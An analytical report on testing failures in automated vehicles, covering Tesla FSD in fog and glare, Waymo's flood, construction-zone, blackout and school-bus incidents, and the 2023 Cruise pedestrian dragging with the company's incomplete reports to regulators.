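Tesla gave a second answer during an earnings call in April 2025, when it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests the software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could well help with glare, since processing can discard detail in very bright areas. It is less likely to help in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

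The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA followed up on July 2, 2026 with a letter containing 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Much of the letter is in effect a list of tests that a camera-only system ought to have passed. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long the system takes to recognise a visibility hazard after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to issue an alert. It also asks for any validation in poor visibility that Tesla carried out before or after the move to cameras alone.

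Two of the requests concern detectors that Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, NHTSA asks how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many times the detector was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm. These figures would show whether Tesla tested the detectors on the conditions in which the cars crashed.

NHTSA also asks for the test records and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already given to the agency. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla had examined cases in which radar helped, but it doesn't show what they tested, when, or whether their conclusion was correct.

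In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

The letter also quotes public statements about FSD. Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions", and chief executive Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements weaken any argument that fog or glare lay outside the intended use, and they give Tesla good reason to test the system in all weather.

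Two of this report's three conditions for a testing failure are probably met. FSD's perception very likely contributed to the crashes, and tests in glare and fog were feasible. Outsiders cannot establish the third, that Tesla omitted those tests or ignored their results, because they cannot read the relevant records. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In 99.9% of its crash reports, Tesla also withholds the field that indicates whether the road was inside the system's operating domain, according to an investigation by the news site Electrek, summarised in ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*.

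Tesla's answers were due by August 12. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or a decision to close the case. NHTSA's 18-month target for an engineering analysis runs until September 2027.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good degradation detector is harder to build than its accuracy score suggests, because degraded conditions are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of driving takes place in them, and that a detector catches 99% of this driving but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal driving. Over 100,000 minutes:

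degraded: 100 minutes, of which the detector flags 99

normal: 99,900 minutes, of which the detector flags 999

share of alarms that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Only about one alarm in eleven is correct. Raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change this. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of normal driving, would make about half the alarms correct.

The result also depends on where people drive. In a valley where fog is present for 2% of driving time, two out of three of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy scenes, 99% would be correct. A developer who reported only the 99% figure would describe the test set accurately but give a very poor idea of what drivers will experience.

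One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm before acting. If errors in successive minutes were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to 0.01% of normal driving, still catch 98% of degraded driving, and make about nine alarms in ten correct. But real errors are seldom independent. If a low sun causes one error, it will probably cause another a moment later. Waiting also takes time the driver needs, and at 65 mph a car travels 29 metres every second.

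Few public measurements of such detectors exist. The false-alarm rate of about a third in *DriveOSS* is a share of points in single lidar scans, not of minutes of driving, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% in this example. It does suggest that 1% is an ambitious assumption for unfamiliar objects. NHTSA has requested Tesla's own counts for glare, fog and dust, among other things.

Drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and a driverless car that stops for every false alarm blocks traffic. Developers are therefore under pressure to make the alarm quieter or less sensitive, much as Uber suppressed hard braking to avoid reacting to false emergencies. This pressure may explain why Tesla softened its alert in 2024, but the company has not made its reasons public. NHTSA has also asked what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes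 caused the system to miss more real hazards.

A developer can reduce the dependence on a yes-or-no alarm by making the car's speed follow the distance it can see:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 65 mph needs about 104 metres to stop. If fog cuts its detection range to 60 metres, it should slow to about 45 mph, as a careful human driver would. To do this, the car must estimate its detection range, which is difficult on an empty road because when the cameras detect nothing ahead, the road may be clear or fog may be hiding an obstacle.

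### Cameras alone or several sensors

One way to tell these cases apart is to use a second type of sensor. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras do not, the disagreement is evidence that the cameras have degraded. A camera-only car can compare its cameras with one another or with a map, but fog affects all of its cameras in much the same way.

The best argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail under different conditions. Radar emits its own radio waves, so glare does not affect it, and it works through most fog and dust. Lidar emits its own light, but thick fog scatters it. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras. Many experts and competitors have warned that cameras alone may be unreliable in poor visibility, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step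 away from having to recall FSD*, which is strongly critical of Tesla, reports that the company's own engineers advised against removing radar. It adds that condensation can form inside the camera housing and that the system does not always detect it.

Musk replies that radar made the system worse. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes these remarks to dispute them, but the claim about radar has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software must choose which reading to use. Automotive radar can return strong echoes from bridges and metal signs, and a car that acts on them may brake when nothing is in its way. Cameras are also cheaper,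 so a company can put them on millions of cars and collect far more training data.

The comparison with human eyes is less convincing. People slow down in fog and lower the visor in glare because they know they cannot see. NHTSA says Tesla's detector failed to detect this loss of visibility. People also crash in fog and glare, so matching them would be a modest goal.

Tesla's strongest evidence is its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures measure the car and its supervising driver together. They also reveal very little about poor visibility, because the average could be excellent even if the system had a serious weakness in fog. If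 0.1% of miles are in degraded conditions and the crash rate there is ten times higher than elsewhere, the overall rate rises by less than 1%.

The case for using several sensors is stronger than the case for cameras alone when a car must detect that a sensor has been blinded, but this does not show that camera-only cars crash more often overall. Tesla was unusually well placed to measure the difference because it used a software update to switch off radar in cars that already had it. Its engineers could have compared the same cars in the same fog with radar on and off. NHTSA has asked for any comparisons of performance across versions or configurations.

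A car with more sensors can still misinterpret what it detects or respond badly. Uber's test car in Tempe and the Waymo car that drove into a flood in April 2026 both had cameras, radar and lidar.

### Waymo and flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that floodwater swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, but a passenger could have drowned.

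The car detected the floodwater but responded wrongly. A test that scored only detection would have counted this run as a success. According to Waymo's description of the defect, the car may slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. Stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, which might explain why the response was weaker there, but Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

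Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operating domain on the day of the incident by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

A rule based on warnings, as in the interim approach, could have kept the San Antonio car off the road, since two flash-flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. A sudden downpour in Atlanta a month later, on May 20, showed the weakness of that approach. An empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect, Waymo said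 in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The same storm submerged several ordinary cars.

Another car was carrying a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. By her account in the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car got stuck three times, and Waymo staff had to reverse it out twice. It once entered a flooded road at normal speed, and another time it took the lane with deeper water while cars in the next lane were getting through. If she is right about the speed, the car seems not to have detected the flood at all, which is a different problem from the one in San Antonio.

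Weather alerts indicate where flooding is likely, but they do not detect water on the road. AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. The company did say it would improve the software's ability to detect and avoid flash floods.

Cars can also be too cautious. In early May, a Waymo car stalled at water on a road in Austin that human drivers in the adjacent lane crossed without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. The depth of water is hard to judge because the surface hides the road. A useful test would include both water that the car should cross and water that it should not cross, and count both kinds of error.

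By November Waymo was acting earlier. It tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area on November 18, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets. A smaller fleet puts fewer cars at risk, but those still on the road need to recognise deep water.

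### Closed freeways and construction zones

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones that spring. The first events, one on April 11 and five on April 19, took place in Phoenix. In all six, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

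On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video headline about a Bay Area couple who said their car sped through such a zone, followed by police.

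These causes need separate tests. To check recognition, testers can vary the spacing of cones, the signs and the lighting, and include layouts the developers kept out of training. A wrong priority may appear only when two hazards occur together. For example, a car might stay on its side of a line of cones on an empty road but drive between them when another vehicle brakes sharply in front. Testing cones and braking vehicles separately would miss this, much as separate tests of pedestrians and bicycles would have missed the problem in Tempe.

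Road works are common on freeways, and the Phoenix closures had been planned. Waymo could therefore have run such tests before it offered driverless freeway rides. The recall report does not state whether it did. The second set of events suggests that after Phoenix, Waymo concentrated on known closures and ramp signs and did not sufficiently check other ways into a construction zone.

After the May events Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. This time it changed the driving software. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Slowing reduces the danger even when the car recognizes the zone late. Waymo also gave remote assistance staff more scope to help a car in this situation. It began to resume freeway service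 on June 25, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by June 29.

### The San Francisco blackout

A system can fail inside its domain, even with clean sensors and a familiar task, if many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

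Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

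The waiting cars were a hazard to other people. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The company paused service at 6 p.m. City officials later heard of 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo told them that about 70 people were on duty at any time to assist its entire fleet and apologised for being hard to reach, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

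A rough calculation suggests that the average rate of requests does not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place within four hours and each had prompted a request, about 29 requests would have arrived each minute, and 70 people could have spent 2.4 minutes on each. Either the requests came in sharp bursts, they took much longer than that, or something else delayed the answers. The mobile network is one possible cause, since CBS News also reports that it failed and that cars lost contact with the company. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its published account.

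Waymo needed a load test, in which hundreds of simulated cars send requests for help at the same time while engineers measure how long they wait. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because a single request gets a quick answer. Companies that run large websites do load tests routinely, and they require no cars on the road. The case fits this report's definition of a testing failure only loosely, because the confirmation rule was a deliberate design choice and learned software may have played little part. But Waymo said it was refining the rule "to match our current scale", which suggests that it had not tested the arrangement for a fleet of this size.

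Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and to revise its emergency procedures. This should reduce requests and shorten queues, but each car then depends more on its own software at junctions where drivers may be confused. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, instead blames regulators for existing rules. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required them to have one.

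Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that, after robotaxis respond poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they can handle an earthquake. His and Cummings's comments appear in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo could run much of this test in simulation. Engineers would turn off every traffic light, block some streets with debris, cut the connection to part of the fleet, and count how many cars get through the intersections without remote help.

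## What the vehicle does after a first collision

Some of the Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout obstructed other traffic, so stopping is not always safe. After a collision, the choice between stopping and driving on is even harder, because someone may be lying against the car or underneath it.

### Stopping in place or pulling over

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise safe state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that SAE International's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which, despite the name, need not be the least risky option available. California's definition covers system failures and human drivers who do not take over when asked, but it does not mention collisions.

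Suppose another car clips a robotaxi on a motorway at night. If the robotaxi stops in its lane, a lorry may hit it from behind, so it should pull over. If the robotaxi has hit a pedestrian on a city street, moving even a metre could crush them. Pulling over makes sense only if:

chance that a person is trapped × harm of moving < expected harm of staying put

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the expected harm of blocking a slow street for a minute, the software should move the car only when it estimates less than a 0.1% chance of dragging someone. Staying stopped is more dangerous on a fast road, so the software can accept a higher chance there.

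After a collision, driverless taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco either made an emergency stop and stayed there or pulled over in the outermost lane. The software chose between the two based on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact, and how severe the collision seemed.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Market and 5th Streets. After their light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

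Cruise (2024) later published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table combines Exponent's figures with the timeline Koopman compiled from the same material. Times start when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | A pedestrian, who it soon predicts will cross the car's lane |
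| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane | A pedestrian |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A pedestrian and a car, neither expected in its path |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan | An intermittent track |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands face down in the car's lane | An intermittent track |
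| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering | Occupied space of unknown type |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | A side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops, having run over her | An unsuitable place to stop |
| 1.83 | Above 0 | The car starts to pull over | Her legs, briefly, without a label or track |
| 5.8 | Not published | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault response | A vehicle malfunction |
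| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good | No person underneath |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

The Nissan hit the pedestrian first, and its driver fled. Police found that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian. Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car had "unavoidably struck her".

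This defence holds for the last fraction of a second. Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to stop. But she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so the software would have had to respond with no delay. Braking a little later could still have made the impact less severe, although Exponent did not calculate by how much.

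The defence is weaker from the moment the Nissan hit her, which one of the Cruise car's cameras recorded. The published speeds imply that the car then travelled about 23.4 metres before reaching her. Starting from 7.9 m/s (17.6 mph), the braking needed to stop within that distance was:

7.9² ÷ (2 × 23.4) ≈ 1.3 m/s²

That is gentle braking, and 2 m/s² would have been enough even if the software had taken a full second to respond. Exponent suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline of 2.1 seconds after that impact.

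Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more persuasive. It estimates that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have responded in time. Some might not have noticed the first collision. But the Cruise car was already tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would cross the car's own, but not whether the two would cross each other. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate the collision as a contributing factor.

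Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still in its lane. Its learned prediction model had correctly estimated that she would be clear in time, but the extra speed left it less time to react to anything unexpected. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around people. Besides two reported crashes, it had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

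### Why the car moved again

The dragging was Cruise's own failure. The collision software worked out where an impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid all of her from the lidars except one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a less severe side collision, and made the car pull over.

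A second error then made the car move. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and searched for another.

In Tempe, changes in the pedestrian's label had disrupted the prediction of her path. In San Francisco, Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the missing label did not affect the car's response after impact. The error was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. A test that checked only whether the software recognised a vulnerable person would have missed this fault.

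The car had other evidence that a person was trapped. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Her body also resisted the car's motion, and a wheel slipped. The software treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle malfunction and ended the pullover. This function was not designed to detect people, but it kept the car from dragging her farther. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it was programmed to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

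Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging. Waiting several seconds would have done little harm on a street with a 25 mph limit. But the staff would also have needed better footage, because the first clip they received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, which they classed as minor.

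Cruise's stranded vehicles had blocked traffic and emergency crews, and the city had complained. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move after a collision, but he considers it a poor reason to move a car that has just hit an unidentified object.

### Was it a testing failure?

Learned software very probably contributed to the dragging, which would meet the first of the three conditions for a testing failure. The collision software relied on an incorrect object track from perception. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction stage as a deep-learning model, but the redactions hide which parts of perception and collision detection Cruise trained and which it wrote by hand.

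Whether a test was feasible depends on how one describes the scenario. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Test designers only had to ask what the car would do after hitting someone low on the ground in front of it, who might have tripped, fallen off a bicycle or collapsed. They did not need to imagine a pedestrian who crosses safely, stops in the next lane, and is then thrown back by another car, which few would have done. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

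Engineers could have run the test on a closed track with a soft dummy. Three postures, five positions across the bumper, three speeds, and a correct or faulty map make 90 combinations. After each impact, they would compare the software's estimate of where the car hit the dummy with the actual point of impact, and check that the car stayed still. Simulation could cover many more cases, but it would need to reproduce the sensors' blind spots close to the bodywork. A simulator that gave the collision software the dummy's exact position would have hidden this fault.

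The tests should also include cases in which the car ought to move, such as a light knock from another vehicle on a fast road. Otherwise a developer could pass every test by programming the car never to move after a collision.

The remaining condition is that Cruise skipped such a test or ignored its result. This is likely but unproven, since Cruise's test records are not public. The company might instead have run many trials with dummies in positions that the lidars could detect, and missed the effect of one raised leg. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so the system apparently worked as Cruise had built it. Cruise had chosen to have the car pull over after some collisions, but the dragging was not an accepted design choice, because the car had mistaken a frontal impact for a side one.

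### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on November 2, covered 950 driverless systems. The software was produced from October 2021 to October 2023, so the defect may have been on the road for up to two years. Cruise changed the collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. As with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, engineers already knew which event the new software had to handle. The report does not explain how the update works, or whether Cruise also corrected the map or made the software react to a collision in the next lane. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official form, lists the cause as "not reported".

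Cruise searched its driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations to find out how often the fault could recur. This took about three weeks, which suggests the tools already existed or were quick to build. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise had driven just over five million miles in total, so on this estimate it would probably never have found the problem through road driving. At the same rates, 950 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and almost five a year. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". That was true for a single car, but a business of the size Cruise was trying to build would have had such collisions regularly.

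### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Driverless cars with the defect stayed in service in California until the state suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and elsewhere until the company paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later.

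In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. Its staff did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in three meetings, and NHTSA's officials did not see the part where the car moved again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but a forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

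Cruise was more open with some officials. It discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day, and sent NHTSA the full video in the afternoon. But the written crash report it filed about an hour later left out the dragging, even though the form asked for post-crash details, and so did its ten-day report. Journalists saw a video that ended at about the moment of impact. Even after Cruise's managers knew that the car had moved again, the company kept telling journalists that it had stopped immediately.

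Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, amend four other crash reports, and report regularly on its software updates and traffic violations. Two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, had earlier found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but not the regulators.

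The missing seconds contained the most useful evidence for anyone who tests automated vehicles. The nine seconds after the impact show that the robotaxi could not detect a person underneath it, a fault that a regulator could ask every other operator to test for. A video that stops at the impact shows only a reckless human driver and a robotaxi with little time to react. NHTSA says it discovered the omission only after viewing footage it had requested from Cruise.

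Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions cover most of the rules the software used to rate a collision's severity and choose its response. Other companies can therefore reproduce how the woman was lying, but they cannot compare Cruise's rules with their own.

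## Software updates that break working behaviour

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all responded to the failures described so far with new software. An update can repair a fault in every car within days, but it can also break something that used to work. Engineers call this a regression, and they check for it by rerunning old tests on each new version, which is known as regression testing. The best-documented case on public roads began in September 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis started driving on after stopping for school buses, while the buses' stop arms (signs that swing out from the side) were still extended.

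### Why learned software is harder to retest

In hand-written code, an engineer can usually trace which functions depend on the line that changed and concentrate the tests there. Retraining a neural network can adjust all of its parameters at once, so its output may shift for any input, including situations that nobody meant to change. The average score can rise all the same. Suppose the old version of a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test cases, and the new version corrects 80 of them but fails on 50 cases that the old one got right:

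new errors = 100 − 80 + 50 = 70

An update might raise a model's accuracy from 99.0% to 99.3% but make it fail in 50 situations it used to handle. That may be acceptable if the 50 failures are harmless and unrelated, but it is dangerous if most of them involve stopped school buses. Testers therefore need to examine the individual cases that went from right to wrong, as well as overall accuracy.

A change in one module can also break an unchanged one. For example, a planner might treat a bus as about to leave when the prediction model puts the chance above 50%. For a bus at the kerb with its lights flashing, the old model gives 30% and the new one gives 60%. The new model may still be more accurate overall, but the car behaves differently because the new output crosses a threshold that engineers chose for the old model. Testing the new model alone might not reveal this, and neither would testing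 the planner with predictions saved from the old model.

### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025 introduced a fault that sometimes made a car waiting for a school bus drive on, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved out of the way.

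The rule makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out. But as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a school bus with its stop arm extended is not about to move, so a car has no reason to clear a path for it.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the driverless fleet |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
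| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| October 29 | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 12 illegal passes |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to issue a hotfix, an update outside its normal schedule |
| November 5 | Waymo starts installing the hotfix |
| November 17 | Every affected car has it |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

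Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions. Its monitoring detected the September 22 event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. Engineers found the cause in October, after passes had become more frequent. Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and took another 18 days to update every car.

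Nobody was hurt, so these were at most near misses, but the three conditions for a testing failure still apply. Waymo uses learned models for prediction, so learned software very probably contributed, although the recall report does not state whether the August change involved retraining. A test was clearly feasible, since school buses are common on the streets where Waymo operates. It is unknown whether Waymo omitted the test or ignored its result. NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo in December for every relevant test and simulation and their findings, but the recall report does not describe how Waymo tested the August release.

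### Did the fix work?

On November 20, Austin's school district told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of these passes happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working.

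The dates do not quite support that conclusion. The latest of the 19 passes was on November 14 (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*), three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix, so all five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's mistake here was to reassure the district before updating the whole fleet.

Later passes are better evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24. If the five additional passes all came after the fix, and schools were closed for about three of the eight weeks, the rate was a little under one per school week. That is lower than the old rate of 1.5, but the numbers are small. The old rate would produce about eight passes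 on average in that time, and five or fewer about one time in five.

The fix may have corrected the regression but left an older fault in place. In videos described by NewsNation, some cars did not stop at all, and others passed the first stop arm and then stopped abruptly beside the bus. Koopman argues that the recall's explanation does not fit such cases. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the regression, while Austin alone had counted 19 passes by the same date. Atlanta's schools reported six passes between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so some may have happened before the August release.

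In December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The company said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was working on how the cars recognise a bus's signals, a separate problem from the rule about blocking. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Those violations do not show that the session was useless, because new data takes time to reach the cars in a release. But a parking lot without traffic could not have tested how a car behaves when other drivers are passing the bus.

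On January 12, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered a query from a Waymo car about a school bus's signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was approaching from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers then passed the bus before the agent replied.

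The software's first response was therefore correct, and the car would probably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered "Yes". The software's question also suggests that it was uncertain about the signals, a problem the recall report does not mention. Under a safer rule, an agent's answer could hold the car in place, but the car could pass a possible school bus only if its own perception agreed with the agent. Some cars would then get stuck beside parked buses. On December 3, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed.

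The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents together. It added another illegal pass of a school bus, on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

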